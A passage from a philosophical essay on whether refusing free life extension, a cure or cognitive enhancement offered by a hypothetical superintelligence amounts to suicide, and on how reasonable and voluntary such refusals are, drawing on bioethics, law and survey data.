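Agar's comparison with smokers fits the first motive much better than the second. Smokers accept a shorter life because they want cigarettes, but a woman with the second motive wants the shorter life itself. Davis's concession covers people who don't act in order to shorten their lives, and this woman comes uncomfortably close to doing so.

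Agar would answer that someone who refuses life extension wants a recognizably human life, with all its stages from infancy to old age, and that choosing such a life isn't choosing death. But such a life includes its ending, so the disagreement is about whether wanting your life to end at roughly the usual time counts as intending to die. Whether such a life is reasonable to want is a separate question.

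### Causing, foreseeing and intending death

Definitions of suicide differ on whether refusing life extension counts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Suicide* warns that moral judgments easily influence these definitions, since people are more willing to call a villain's death suicide than a hero's. It discusses three possible criteria for suicide: that the person caused her death, foresaw it, or intended it.

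Dowie (2020) argues in *What is Suicide?* that a person dies by suicide if she is the proximate cause of her own death, meaning roughly that her conduct is close enough to the death for the law to attribute the death to her. She need not have intended to die. Dowie models suicide on homicide, which includes many unintended killings, so suicides can be negligent or even accidental. Omissions can also count. Dowie's example is a patient with emphysema who learns that he will die within six months unless he stops smoking and gets treatment, and who does neither.

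Refusing the cure is very similar, so by this test it is probably suicide. Life extension is harder to classify. Dowie asks what we would say if one person did the same thing to another. If a nurse withheld the cure from a patient who wanted it, and the patient died, we might well call that a homicide. If a clinic withheld life extension from a 70-year-old who then died of heart failure at 85, few people today would say the clinic had killed her, though they might in a world where everyone else lives for centuries. The causal test therefore has the same weakness as theories that measure harm against an ordinary life, since its result depends on what people are used to.

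In 1897, the sociologist Émile Durkheim defined suicide as acting, or failing to act, while knowing that death will result. The woman who refuses the cure knows that she will die as a result. But the woman who is offered life extension knows that she will die eventually whatever she answers, so the definition needs to compare when she would die under each answer. The Stanford entry makes this comparison when it discusses "hastening" death, which means making it come earlier than it otherwise would.

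By that standard, refusing life extension hastens her death by 485 years on average. Accepting 400 years when 500 are available hastens it by 100 years, and nearly every citizen of Banks's Culture would count as a suicide. Foresight was already a doubtful test, because a soldier who dies shielding comrades from an explosion also foresees death. Once very long lives are free, knowingly dying earlier than necessary becomes too common to be what makes a death a suicide.

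Most philosophers therefore appeal to intention. In the Stanford entry's rough formulation, a person's behavior is suicidal if and only if she believes it will hasten her death and she intends to die by it. But hardly anyone wants death for its own sake; people who die by suicide usually see it as a way to get something else, such as relief from pain. So a Will-not can't show that her refusal isn't suicidal just by saying that her real aim is a natural life.

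When a woman refuses a cure for a deadly infection, it seems more useful to ask whether her death is part of her aim. It is if she refuses because she has had enough of living, but not if her religion forbids the treatment, since she would then be happy for the infection to clear up by itself. The same test applies to refusing life extension, except that a woman who wants to stop living at about 85 doesn't want to die yet, and may take blood pressure pills every morning to help her reach that age.

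Two philosophers Dowie discusses would probably disagree about whether this woman's refusal is suicide. Michael Cholbi counts a self-killing as intentional if the person rationally endorses her own death in the circumstances, and this woman endorses hers 15 years in advance. Daniel Hill counts a death as suicide only if the person takes an active part in the chain of events that leads to it, but she only lets aging continue.

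According to the Stanford entry, many psychologists who study suicide treat it as a matter of degree that depends on a person's beliefs, attitudes and strength of intention. That approach suits refusals of life extension, since a woman who enjoys her life but doesn't want 500 years of it is very different from the people the word "suicide" usually brings to mind.

### Refusing treatment in law and medicine

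The US Supreme Court considered an argument related to Davis's in *Vacco v. Quill* (1997). New York let patients refuse life support but prohibited doctors from helping anyone end their life, and the challengers argued that this treated similar patients differently. The Court rejected the comparison because the two acts differ in causation and intent. *Ethical and Legal Concerns Associated With Withdrawing Mechanical Circulatory Support* (Mueller, 2022) quotes Chief Justice William Rehnquist's opinion that a patient who refuses life-sustaining treatment "dies from an underlying fatal disease or pathology". Rehnquist added that the right to refuse treatment rests on bodily integrity and freedom from unwanted touching, not on a right to hasten death.

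Mueller, a physician, reports that American courts and medical ethicists consider withholding a treatment equivalent to withdrawing one. They hold that a patient need not be terminally ill to refuse treatment, and that a doctor who carries out an informed refusal is not assisting a suicide. Professional codes of ethics also allow patients to refuse any treatment, including one that keeps them alive, if they conclude that its burdens outweigh its benefits.

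The courts accept something like Davis's second step, since they see no difference between stopping a machine and never starting a treatment. But they reject his first step, that disconnecting the machine is suicide. Anyone who shares their view can agree with Davis that refusing life extension is just like disconnecting yourself, and still conclude that neither is suicide.

Moeller and colleagues point out that someone who has halted her aging and eventually wants to die could either end her life or let herself age naturally. They list these as two different options, but if Davis's comparison with life support holds, both are suicide. In that case, someone who accepts the treatment and tires of life at 300 will face the same problem then.

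The Court's reasoning about causation fits the free offers fairly well. The woman who refuses the cure dies of her infection. The woman who refuses life extension has no fatal disease when she refuses, but she will get one later, perhaps heart disease at 85, and it will be recorded as the cause of her death.

Intent is less straightforward. Mueller says that doctors may withdraw a treatment if the aim is to remove something the patient finds burdensome and not to end the patient's life. He mainly means the doctor's intention. By this reasoning, a superintelligence that respects the woman's refusal isn't assisting a suicide, but this doesn't settle whether her refusal is suicide. In *When Suicide Is Not Suicide* (2015), the psychiatrist Michael Bostwick distinguishes suicide from other self-inflicted harm in hospitals, such as not following treatment, partly by whether the patients themselves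 meant to hasten death.

Classifying a refusal as suicide can affect whether clinicians respect it. Aleksy Tarasenko-Struc, in *Do Suicide Attempters Have a Right Not to Stabilized in an Emergency?*, reports that American emergency departments normally stabilize any adult who arrives after a suicide attempt, even one who seems competent and refuses. Clinicians would normally respect a similar refusal from a competent patient with an ordinary illness. Tarasenko-Struc thinks clinicians should generally err on the side of treating people who have attempted suicide, because they usually can't establish how competent such a patient is. A superintelligence presumably could, and the woman in this example is assumed to be competent.

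*From Paternalism to Suicide Prevention* (2025), on the Blog of the APA, gives two reasons why suicide prevention seems to make a good case for paternalism. The person often gives up a longer and better life, and there often seems to be reason to suspect that her judgment is impaired. Only the first could be true of a competent woman who understands an offer of life extension and refuses it. People who call her suicidal may assume, without checking, that her judgment is impaired.

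One could also call the refusal suicide and deny that this changes what others may do. In *The Right to Refuse Treatment*, N. A. Davis (not John Davis) rejects attempts to limit that right to refusals that aren't suicidal. On that view, John Davis could be right about the Will-nots without anyone gaining the authority to treat them.

### When the treatment has no burden

Catholic teaching forbids suicide but lets patients decline some life-sustaining treatments. It distinguishes between ordinary and extraordinary means of preserving life. Patients have a duty to accept ordinary treatment, which offers a reasonable hope of benefit without excessive burden. They may refuse extraordinary treatment, which offers too little hope or involves too much pain, danger or expense. How common or advanced a treatment is does not determine which kind it is. As Sarah Kothe summarizes the teaching in *Unfaithful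 Means* (2018), dying patients need not use every available treatment and may decline one that is futile or overly burdensome, but active euthanasia is forbidden.

When a cure is free, almost nothing could make it extraordinary. It is therefore an ordinary treatment, and a Catholic would have a duty to accept it.

Orthodox Jewish medical ethics reaches the same result. Steinberg (2015), in *Risky Treatments*, explains that a patient may refuse a dangerous treatment and that doing so isn't suicide. But the patient must accept a potentially life-saving treatment if it is very likely to succeed.

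Applied mechanically, the Catholic test makes life extension obligatory too, because the benefit is enormous and the burden is nil. Many Catholics would not expect to have a duty to live to 570. Applying the test this way assumes that the duty to preserve life has no upper limit, which is doubtful. Labrecque (2010) reported in a study of Catholic thought on the subject, *In Saecula Saeculorum*, that the Church had not yet ruled on whether radical life extension was permissible or desirable. Steinberg describes the Jewish duty as one of treating illness, so whether it covers life extension may depend on whether aging is an illness.

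The woman might reply that the 500 years are a burden, but the burden of a treatment is different from the burden of the life it makes possible. A patient who stops chemotherapy because it makes her wretched would be glad to live on without it. If the woman refuses a painless pill because she finds the prospect of more life a burden, she is refusing it to avoid having that life, which is much closer to what the Church forbids.

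In real hospitals, it is hard to tell whether patients object to a treatment or don't want to go on living, because most treatments that keep very sick people alive are unpleasant. The superintelligence's treatments are not, so the woman would find it much harder to say that she objects only to the treatment. She still could if the thought of a machine altering her body horrifies her. Otherwise, the better the offer, the more her refusal looks like a decision about whether to go on living.

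### Ezekiel Emanuel's plan

Ezekiel Emanuel, a physician and bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, announced a refusal of this kind in advance in his 2014 Atlantic essay "Why I Hope to Die at 75". The Los Angeles Times' *Why Ezekiel Emanuel is wrong to 'hope' for death at 75* (2014) describes him as a vigorous 57-year-old with no known chronic disease. From 75 he would accept pain relief and other palliative care, but no cancer screening or treatment, no heart surgery, no flu shots and no antibiotics. Antibiotics are about as close as ordinary medicine comes to the free cure, since they are usually cheap and safe and can save a life.

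Emanuel denies that this is suicide. In MIT Technology Review's *A doctor and medical ethicist argues life after 75 is not worth living* (2019), he says he isn't going to die at 75 and isn't asking for euthanasia, but will stop taking treatments whose sole justification is to prolong his life. He also strongly opposes legalizing euthanasia and assisted suicide, according to Live Science's *'I Hope to Die at 75'*.

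His denial fails the foresight test because he knows he may die of an infection that antibiotics would have cured. The intention test is less clear. He would refuse a drug precisely because all it does is prolong his life, which sounds like wanting a shorter one. But if he is alive and well at 85 without having taken any antibiotics, his plan has not failed. In that respect he resembles Agar's climber, and his denial seems fair.

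His main reason is decline. *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy-Five* (Ringel, Ringel and Caplan, 2025) summarizes his view that after 75, people's minds and bodies deteriorate so much that their remaining years are a burden to them and to those who love them. The paper replies that research on aging aims to extend the *healthy* part of life, so it could remove the problem he describes.

Gounder reports in *The Inside Scoop on Longevity* that Emanuel hasn't changed his mind about 75 and that he fears dementia, not death. But he has made an exception for the Covid vaccine, which he would now take after 75 to reduce his risk of death, hospitalization or complications, according to the Stanford Center on Longevity's *Five Questions*. He doesn't turn 75 until 2032, so nobody knows whether he will follow the rest of his plan.

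A treatment that halted aging would prevent the decline and so remove most of his case. But he also told MIT Technology Review that people who stay vigorous into their 80s and 90s mostly spend their time on what he calls play, such as hiking and riding motorcycles, and that a life made up mainly of play probably isn't meaningful. Better health wouldn't answer that objection, and living that way for another 485 years might strengthen it.

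## How much is lost by refusing, and can the refusal still be reasonable?

Whether or not refusing life extension is suicide, the woman who refuses it loses 485 years on average, compared with about 80 for a baby who dies today. If we measure a loss by the good years it removes, hers is far larger than any that people could choose before the superintelligence arrived.

Measuring it this way relies on the deprivation account, the view that death is bad for a person because of the good life it takes from them. The philosopher Thomas Nagel defended this view in his 1970 essay "Death". The oldest objection comes from Epicurus, who argued in ancient Greece that death can't be bad for us because we no longer exist once it comes, so we never experience it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002) explains the usual reply, that something can be bad for us just by keeping good things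 from us. For example, an anesthetic that makes a woman sleep through her daughter's wedding is bad for her even though she feels nothing.

Most of the refuser's loss falls in centuries when she will be dead, so it is hard to say *when* she is worse off. The philosopher Fred Feldman thinks she can be worse off without there being a time when she is. Her life as a whole contains less good than the longer one would have, and this, if true, is timelessly true, like the fact that 6 is less than 7.

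### The same death at 85

Suppose a bus kills her at 85. Without the superintelligence, a woman of that age with her pattern of risk could expect to live about six and a half more years, so she loses those years. If she had accepted the treatment at 70, her yearly risk of death would still be 1 in 500 and she could expect another 500 years, so she would lose more than 75 times as much life in the same accident.

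Jeff McMahan, in *Death and the Value of Life* (1988), describes a similar pair of deaths. Faust and Fred are old friends who have had equally long and good lives. Mephistopheles gives Faust an elixir of youth and asks for nothing in return. On the first day of Faust's new youth, a bus kills both men. McMahan says death is worse for Faust because it takes a second youth from him. But he doesn't think Faust is more unfortunate overall, since Fred's misfortune was never to get the elixir.

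The refuser is like Fred, except that she could have had the elixir. If she doesn't intend to change her mind, being killed by the bus deprives her of only six and a half years, and she misses the other centuries because she chose to go on aging. So the superintelligence's arrival doesn't make her *death* much worse.

McMahan also explains why people rarely call it a tragedy when someone dies very old. He imagines Gerry, who dies of a heart attack at the biological limit of human life, when something else would soon have killed him. McMahan ignores the possibility that Gerry might have stopped aging, because a world in which that happened would be too different from ours to be a guide to what he lost. Gerry has also had a fair share of life by any reasonable expectation, McMahan says. The free offer makes both points less comforting, since the woman only has to say yes to stop aging, and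 people who watch their neighbors live for centuries will probably come to expect the same.

### No age at which to stop

The philosopher Ingemar Patrick Linden wants everyone to have what he calls contingent immortality, the ability to live as long as they like unless an accident or a murderer kills them. In *A Philosopher's Case Against Death*, he attacks the "Wise View", which holds that only an untimely death is bad and that we should accept death after a full life. He thinks this view is false and discourages people from trying to slow aging. He also regards the length of a natural life as an accident of evolution. Humans might have evolved to live for 50 years or 500, so calling a century natural gives us no reason to stop there.

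But the Wise View is popular. Linden reports that the writer David Ewing Duncan asked about 30,000 people at his talks how long they would like to live, and let them imagine breakthroughs in anti-aging medicine. About 60% chose 80 years, 30% chose 120, and fewer than 1% chose forever. In a 2013 Pew Research Center survey, Americans' average ideal lifespan was about 90 years, and only 4% wanted to live past 120. If people meant what they said, many would refuse the superintelligence's offer.

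Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that people who refuse life extension would be making an exception they can't justify. Everyone agrees that it is good to pull a six-year-old off the railroad tracks and to cure a sick 45-year-old. He thinks it is equally good to save a 95-year-old from dying of old age, or to restore a 120-year-old to full health. Anyone who disagrees has to say at what age saving a life stops being good, and why.

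The lack of an exact age isn't a serious problem for the refuser, since some people are old even though there is no exact day on which a person becomes old. Yudkowsky's examples also involve rescuing people who presumably want to be saved, so someone can agree that we should rescue a 150-year-old who wants to live and still think it reasonable for another 150-year-old to decline.

A harder problem is that enough cures would add up to life extension. *Tragedy and delight*, by the biologist David Gems (2011), argues that medicine can't separate treating aging from extending life, because aging causes or worsens so many diseases. Gems also points out that this work has no natural end. Smallpox research could stop when smallpox disappeared, but slowing aging only postpones cancer and dementia, and there is always a reason to postpone them further. If the woman accepts a cure for her infection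 at 70, she will presumably be offered one for heart disease at 85 and another for cancer at 92, and she will eventually have to refuse one to keep to a normal lifespan.

### Counting distant centuries for less

The figure of 485 years counts a year in her fifth century as much as next year, which McMahan thinks is a mistake. In *The Time-Relative Account of Interests*, he argues that the strength of a person's present interest in a future good depends on how large the good will be and how strongly her present mind is connected to her mind at that time, through memories, intentions, beliefs and character. He uses this to explain why a fetus's death seems less bad for the fetus than a young adult's death is for the adult, although the fetus loses more years.

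McMahan gives no formula, but a simple one shows how much difference his view could make. Suppose that the connections weaken by half every *h* years, and that each future year counts in proportion to how much of them is left. If the woman's yearly risk of death is *r*, accepting is worth about this many fully connected years:

1 / (*r* + 0.69/*h*)

With *r* at 1 in 500 and *h* at 50, the treatment is worth 63 years to her now. Her 15 years without treatment are still worth about 13, because they come soon.

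| Time for connections to halve | Value of accepting, in years | Value of refusing, in years | Loss from refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| They never weaken | 500 | 15 | 485 |
| 200 years | 183 | 15 | 168 |
| 50 years | 63 | 13 | 50 |
| 10 years | 14 | 9 | 5 |

Nobody knows how fast a mind would change over several centuries. A 70-year-old with the same husband and temper she had at 40 will find the bottom row hard to believe. Even a loss of 50 years is about what someone in a rich country loses by dying at 30 today.

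This discount differs from impatience. Writing about self-interest, Derek Parfit (1984) says that we should discount future goods for uncertainty but not merely for being remote. McMahan discounts her fifth century because she might have little in common with the person living it, so the discount would be small if the treatment preserved her memory and character. The enhancement could therefore raise or lower the value of life extension. A better memory would connect her more closely to her later self, but greatly altering her mind might weaken that connection.

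Ben Bradley rejects McMahan's approach in *The Worst Time to Die* (2008). He holds that death is typically worse the earlier it comes, and argues that views on which it is worst in early adulthood face fatal objections. The refuser's case suggests one reason to doubt McMahan's account. At 300, she would probably care about being 310 as much as she now cares about being 80, but the account leaves this out because it measures only her interests at 70. It may be right about how much reason she has to accept now, but that is a different question from how good the life she turns down would be.

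### Boredom and a changed character

The best-known reason for not wanting to live forever is Bernard Williams's argument that an endless life would become boring. His essay on the Makropulos case discusses Elina Makropulos, a character in a play by Karel Čapek. An elixir has kept her alive for 342 years without growing old, but everything bores her, and she refuses the next dose.

Williams attributes her boredom to the loss of what he calls categorical desires, which give people a reason to go on living. A father who wants to give his daughter a good start in life has such a desire, because he can help her only if he survives. Wanting to eat well for as long as one lives doesn't count, because it gives no reason to stay alive. Williams thinks that anyone who lives long enough with the same character will eventually run out of categorical desires. He doesn't think acquiring new ones would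 help, because a future built around them would have too little to do with what the person wants now.

Nagel, Jonathan Glover and John Martin Fischer deny that a very long life must become dull. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that many people would welcome a gradual change in their interests, and that such a change is much better than annihilation. A woman who loves gardening at 70 and geology at 170 has probably changed less than most people do between 10 and 30.

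Williams also gives little support to a woman who refuses at 70, since he argues against living forever and she would be turning down an average of 500 years. Elina had three extra centuries before she refused. If the woman also became bored at 342, she would have good reason to stop then, but she would already have had 272 more years.

The bioethicist Leon Kass argues that mortality makes life matter, much as we appreciate a flower more because we know it will wither. Ringel and colleagues reply that most of us would be delighted if a tulip lasted another month. Even after treatment, the woman would still be mortal.

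### A recognizably human life

Agar's defense of refusal applies even if the long life would go well. He says we value living longer and getting smarter only provisionally, because these can conflict with other things we care about, such as the relationships humans form with one another. He calls some of these values species-relative. They give many humans a reason to refuse radical changes, but would mean nothing to an extraterrestrial who normally lives for thousands of years. He compares them to a person's affection for places in their hometown that tourists don't care to see. He doesn't claim that every human has to share them.

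In an earlier book, Agar argued that people who stopped aging would live in fear of accidents because they would have so much more to lose. Even a drive to the movies would seem reckless unless the film was over a hundred times better than films are now. Bhattacharya and Simpson (2014), in *Life in Over-abundance*, reply that people mostly ignore such tiny risks, and that a perfectly rational person wouldn't have to stay home either. The argument works only if a trip to the movies is barely worth the risk today. If the drive carries a 1 in 10 million chance of death, someone with 15 years left loses 47 seconds of expected life by going, and someone with 500 years left loses 26 minutes, which is still a worthwhile trade for a good film.

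Bhattacharya and Simpson also say that Agar's idea of human values is too narrow, since using technology to change the conditions of our lives is as human as anything else we do. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks accepting the treatment would be inhuman. But it doesn't make refusing unreasonable, because people can value different parts of human life.

Agar's reason may weaken if everyone else accepts. If the woman refuses the enhancement to stay close to other people, and all her friends then become so clever that she can't follow their conversation, refusing will have ended the relationships she hoped to keep.

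### Love and a limited life

Moeller and colleagues base their defense of a natural lifespan on self-giving love, in which a person is devoted to another's good and feels lucky to serve it. They think Linden's case has weight and acknowledge that death ends loving relationships, but they claim that limits can give love some of its meaning.

The paper compares a short life to monogamy. A person with five spouses might have more company and more help with the children, but many people choose one because they want to devote themselves to one person in a special way, or because loving five people like that might exhaust them. Someone could choose to live for 100 years for the same two reasons. She may also want to know roughly when her life will end, and so how much work remains, just as runners want to know the length of a race. Even an aging body can have value as a record of shared life. The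 paper quotes a letter from a woman in her 60s to her husband, in which her old hands remind her of the brick patio and the gardening, and the scars on his knees remind her of the surgery that let him hike again.

Moeller and colleagues concede that much of this would equally support deciding in advance to live for 200 or 300 years. They still think someone could reasonably choose 100. Longer lives might crowd the job market, for example, and a manual worker might not want another century of labor. However, a superintelligence that can halt aging could presumably do that labor too. They also point out that we know from experience that a life of ordinary length can feel complete, but we don't yet know that about a life of 300 years. This gives the first people who get the offer a good reason to be cautious, though the reason will be much weaker once some of them have reached 300.

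Love can also be a reason to accept. If the woman's husband takes the treatment and she doesn't, she may leave him a widower for more than four centuries. The argument from love therefore works best for a couple who both refuse, or for someone whose family would understand why she refused. Moeller and colleagues claim only that love can make refusing reasonable, which can be true even if love can also make accepting reasonable.

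### Having enough

Some people who refuse may say only that they already have enough. The economist Herbert Simon used the word "satisficing" for settling on an option that is good enough, which makes sense when finding the best one would take too much time or effort. The philosopher Michael Slote goes further and argues that a person who has enough can rationally turn down something she knows would be better for her.

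In one of Slote's examples, a person at work has had a good lunch and would enjoy a free snack from the company refrigerator. She isn't dieting or busy, but she doesn't take the snack because she is fine as she is. Slote also mentions fairy-tale heroes who can have any wish granted and ask only to be comfortably well off. We don't usually think they are irrational for not asking for more.

Philip Pettit objected that someone who sees a better option has a reason to take it and no reason to take the worse one. If getting more has a downside, avoiding it gives her a reason to stop. If more is free, "I have enough" doesn't seem to count against having it. Slote could reply that his snack example already answers this, since the snack is free too. But the snack hardly matters, which may be why nobody objects when she leaves it, and the loss of 485 years is harder to dismiss.

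The Roman poet Lucretius thought someone who has lived well should leave life like a guest who has eaten enough at a banquet. But a full guest will be hungry again by morning, and a 70-year-old in lasting good health would probably find new things to want. A finished novel would be a better comparison, because 30 more chapters could spoil it. The bioethicist Daniel Callahan holds a milder version of Lucretius's view. According to Linden, he believes people can have a full life by 65 and that a death after 80 is sad but not a tragedy.

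If the woman thinks of her life as complete in this way, she isn't satisficing, because she thinks the extra centuries would spoil it and so doesn't see refusing them as a loss. A satisficer admits that the extra centuries would be better for her and accepts the loss.

### People who do not want a cure

The superintelligence would presumably offer to cure deafness and blindness, and some disabled people say they would refuse. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes defends them in her book *The Minority Body* (2016). She argues that disability is a difference that doesn't by itself make a person worse off. It can make some things harder or impossible, and prejudice can make life much worse, but disability can also bring valuable experiences that other people don't have. Barnes thinks we should take disabled people seriously when they say they value their lives as they are.

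McMahan's work on interests partly supports this. He describes a woman with spina bifida, in which the spine doesn't form properly before birth. Without it she would have had a better life by impartial standards, but she would have met different people, done different work and probably married someone else. He thinks she can rationally prefer the life she has, since little of what she cares about would exist in the other one. But he is discussing a past that nobody can change. A cure at 40 would let her keep her husband and children, so this argument gives her less reason to refuse one.

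The philosopher John Harris, whom Bhattacharya and Simpson discuss, says it is rational for a blind person to choose an operation that restores their sight, even though it may change something essential about who they are. But the person could also reasonably refuse because they like their life as it is and belong to a community they don't want to leave.

None of this does much to justify refusing the cure for the woman's infection, because Barnes is defending ways of living and the infection will soon kill her. She would need a reason to die at 70, such as a religious duty or the belief that her life is already complete.

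### Why not try it?

Even if all these reasons are good, the woman could accept the treatment and stop if she didn't like it. Harris jokes that he would happily sample a few million years and see how it goes. Bhattacharya and Simpson point out that any life-extension treatment we can now imagine would have to be repeated regularly, so a person who regretted it could skip the next one.

A trial looks like a very good deal. Suppose she takes the treatment for ten years, then stops, and her body resumes aging from where it left off. At 80 she would have the health of a 70-year-old and could expect to live to about 95. Her chance of dying during the trial would be 2%, compared with 29% over the same ten years without treatment. If she worries that she might be bored or miss growing old, she can find out and still have her old age afterward.

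However, trying it would not help someone who wants her life to end at about 85, because the trial would probably keep her alive past that age. Trying it also requires that she be able to stop, which would be hard if she thought of stopping as suicide.

Moeller and colleagues, by contrast, think even a trial could damage the relationships that make life worth living, because everyone would have to choose when to die. They imagine a 225-year-old telling their spouse of 190 years that death is now preferable to going on together, and the spouse begging, "Am I not enough for you?" People might also watch dozens of loved ones choose death and find it harder to love anyone new. Someone whose trial failed might die feeling estranged from everything that had once given their life meaning.

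Refusing the treatment doesn't fully avoid these conversations. Once it is free, the woman's husband can ask her the same question when she turns it down at 70. She could say that she is growing old as people always have, and that she isn't judging their marriage. That is kinder than the 225-year-old's explanation, but he will still know that she could have stayed.

The trial would also change the person who has to judge it. After ten years she might have new friends and half-finished projects, and want to continue for their sake. Harris would call that a success. But she may not want to become someone who always has a reason to postpone dying, just as a monk might refuse to spend a year in luxury because he expects to enjoy it. If so, telling her she will probably like it won't change her mind.

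### What would make her life better?

How much she loses also depends on what makes a life go well. Philosophers usually distinguish three kinds of theory. Under hedonism, only pleasure and pain matter in themselves. Under desire theories, a life goes well when a person gets what they want. Under objective-list theories, some things, such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them.

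| Theory | Refusing the cure | Refusing life extension | Refusing the enhancement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasure | A loss if the next 15 years would be pleasant on balance | An enormous loss unless the extra centuries would be dull or painful | Unclear, since a cleverer person may not be happier |
| Desire satisfaction | A loss if she has plans for those years | A small loss if only her present desires count, but a huge one if future desires do too | A loss only if it would help her get what she wants |
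| Objective list | A loss of friendship, knowledge and achievement | A huge loss, unless the list also includes a well-shaped life | Probably a loss, since knowledge is on most lists |

Her reasons for refusing matter most on a desire theory. If she wants a life of ordinary length and has no plans that need another century, refusing gives her what she wants. But she might have taken up the cello at 140 and loved it. The philosopher Steven Luper argues that death can harm us by preventing us from forming new desires as well as by frustrating the ones we have. If he is right, she can't protect herself from a loss just by wanting less. On a hedonist view, her wish for a complete life matters only if it affects how she feels.

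The enhancement is the hardest offer to value on any of these theories. We can count years of life, and an extra year would contain familiar things such as meals, friends and work. We have no similar way to count improvements in reasoning. A better memory might not always benefit her either, since she could remember every old quarrel along with every birthday.

Yudkowsky thinks the basic question is easy. He argues that if it is good to protect a boy from a brain disease that would lower his IQ from 120 to 110, it must be good to raise his sister's from 110 to 120. But the boy would lose abilities that his plans and friendships may already depend on, whereas his sister's life is built around the abilities she has. That could make his loss worse than her failure to gain, even if a higher IQ is better for both of them.

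People don't usually consider it a misfortune to lack genius. Nagel suggests that missing a possibility may count as a misfortune only if the possibility was realistic. That explanation doesn't work for the woman, because she can have a brilliant mind by saying yes. She would have to say that great intelligence isn't important to her life, which is easier to believe of a contented gardener than of a mathematician stuck on a proof.

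A large enough enhancement would also change the person who judges its value. Hawkins (2019), in *Well-Being, the Self, and Radical Change*, calls a change radical if it alters several of a person's core values or some deeper feature of their psychology, such as their personality. A modest improvement in memory needn't do either. But if the procedure made the woman lose interest in her garden and care mainly about topology, she might be very glad afterward that she had accepted, even though she would see little to want in that life while deciding.

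## How can a free refusal be told from a mistaken one?

A good reason for refusing protects the woman's choice only if it really is her reason and she knows what she is refusing. Suppose she turns down life extension because she thinks it would keep her bedridden for five centuries. The superintelligence isn't offering that, so she hasn't yet answered its actual offer.

Mill's example of an unsafe bridge in *On Liberty* (1859) shows why it matters whether a choice is mistaken. He argues that if a man is about to cross the bridge and there is no time to warn him, anyone may turn him back, because liberty consists in doing what one desires and the man doesn't desire to fall into the river.

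Mill narrows this permission when crossing is dangerous but not certain to end badly. Only the traveler can then judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the risk. Others should warn him and let him go, unless he is a child, delirious, or too excited or absorbed to think properly. The superintelligence has time to warn the woman, because a short delay in life extension would do her little harm, so the bridge case justifies little more than a conversation with her.

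### Is the choice really hers?

The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg, in *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle*, turned Mill's remarks into a standard of voluntariness. On this standard, a person takes a risk fully voluntarily if she knows all the relevant facts and acts without coercion or compulsion. Misinformation, excitement, drink and poor reasoning make a choice less voluntary. Most choices are neither fully voluntary nor fully involuntary.

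Some choices look so damaging that other people may presume something has gone wrong. A policeman who sees a man about to chop off his own hand with an ax may stop him by force, because hardly anyone would do this with a clear head. But the man must have a chance to rebut the presumption. Feinberg imagines a tribunal that looks for evidence that the man is calm, competent and free. The stronger the presumption against him, the better the evidence must be. The tribunal has to find out whether the choice is his, not whether it is wise.

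Feinberg also imagines a patient, Mr. Roe, who asks his doctor for a harmful drug. If Roe wrongly believes the drug is harmless, he isn't choosing to harm himself, and the state may stop him. If he says he wants the harm, he has to convince a panel that he is choosing voluntarily. Feinberg thinks that if Roe says the pleasure is worth the damage, the state can hardly declare his philosophy unsound.

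A woman who refuses life extension may think the treatment doesn't work, she may want to die sooner, or she may think that a life that includes old age is better for her than 485 more years. Feinberg (1971), in *Legal Paternalism*, wants to protect convictions like the last one, but he allows an exception that could apply to her. If Roe's drug gives an hour of mild euphoria followed by a painful death, the trade is so bad that it suggests he isn't choosing voluntarily. Someone who sees little value in growing old might say the same about her refusal. However, Feinberg also warns that perfectly rational people can have desires that other rational people find unreasonable, so one strange desire is weak evidence that a person is irrational in general.

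Refusals of the three offers need different amounts of checking. Very few people would calmly choose to die of an infection that a painless treatment could clear, so if she refuses the cure, there is a strong presumption that the refusal is mistaken. If the infection is about to kill her, the superintelligence could reasonably hold it in check for a few days while it finds out whether she is depressed or under pressure from a relative. Refusing life extension or the enhancement isn't an emergency, so the superintelligence doesn't need to do anything to her body while they talk.

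### What people say they want

Feinberg's presumption applies to harmful conduct that most calm people would avoid, so whether it applies here depends partly on how many people would refuse.

In spring 2013, the Pew Research Center asked American adults whether they would want treatments that slow aging and let them live to at least 120. Pew's *Living to 120 and Beyond* reports that 56% said no and 38% said yes. Yet 68% thought that most people would want the treatments, so most respondents were wrong about what others wanted.

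Pew asked a different question in September 2025: "If you had a choice, until what age would you want to live?" The average answer from 8,750 adults was 91, according to Pew Research Center's *On average, Americans want to live until they're 91* (2025). Only 5% chose an age above 120 (Pew Research Center, 2025, detailed results). The survey did not accept answers above 200, so respondents could not have chosen 570.

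People are even less keen on enhancement, at least when it involves surgery. In a November 2021 survey reported in Pew Research Center's *AI and Human Enhancement*, 78% of American adults said they would not want a brain chip to help them process information better, and 20% said they would. But 51% expected such chips to cause unwanted changes to the brain "a lot" of the time, and the superintelligence's procedure has no such side effects.

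Most people say they would refuse life extension or the enhancement, so on these figures nobody could presume that a woman who refuses either one isn't thinking straight. That could change once the treatments existed. If 98% of people accepted them, her refusal would begin to look like that of the man with the ax, even if her reasoning stayed the same.

The surveys also don't show what people would choose if they understood the free offer. The 2013 question didn't promise good health, and two-thirds of respondents expected doctors to offer the treatments before fully understanding their effects. The biologist Cynthia Kenyon wondered whether the public knew that the real aim of such research is better health, and she compared the treated animals to a 90-year-old who looks 45 (Neergaard, 2013, *Live to 120?*).

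Far more people want a very long life if they are promised good health. *Bridging expectations and science* describes a study by Donner and colleagues in which 79.7% of respondents wanted to live past 120 if they were sure of staying physically and mentally well. Without that assurance, 65.3% preferred to stop at 85. In a survey of 1,000 American adults, 61% said they would pause their biological age at a particular year if they could (McKeever, 2026, *Exclusive Survey Shows What Americans Would Give Up for a Longer Life*). But 13% would not want to extend their lives under any circumstances, according to Habertürk's Turkish report on the same survey, *Birkaç yıl daha fazla yaşamak uğruna hayatımızdan neleri çıkarmaya hazırız?*.

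Misinformation is the easiest mistake to rule out for a particular person. The superintelligence can ask the woman to describe the offer in her own words, correct whatever she has wrong, and ask again. If she still says no once she knows that she would stay healthy and could stop whenever she liked, her refusal doesn't rest on those errors.

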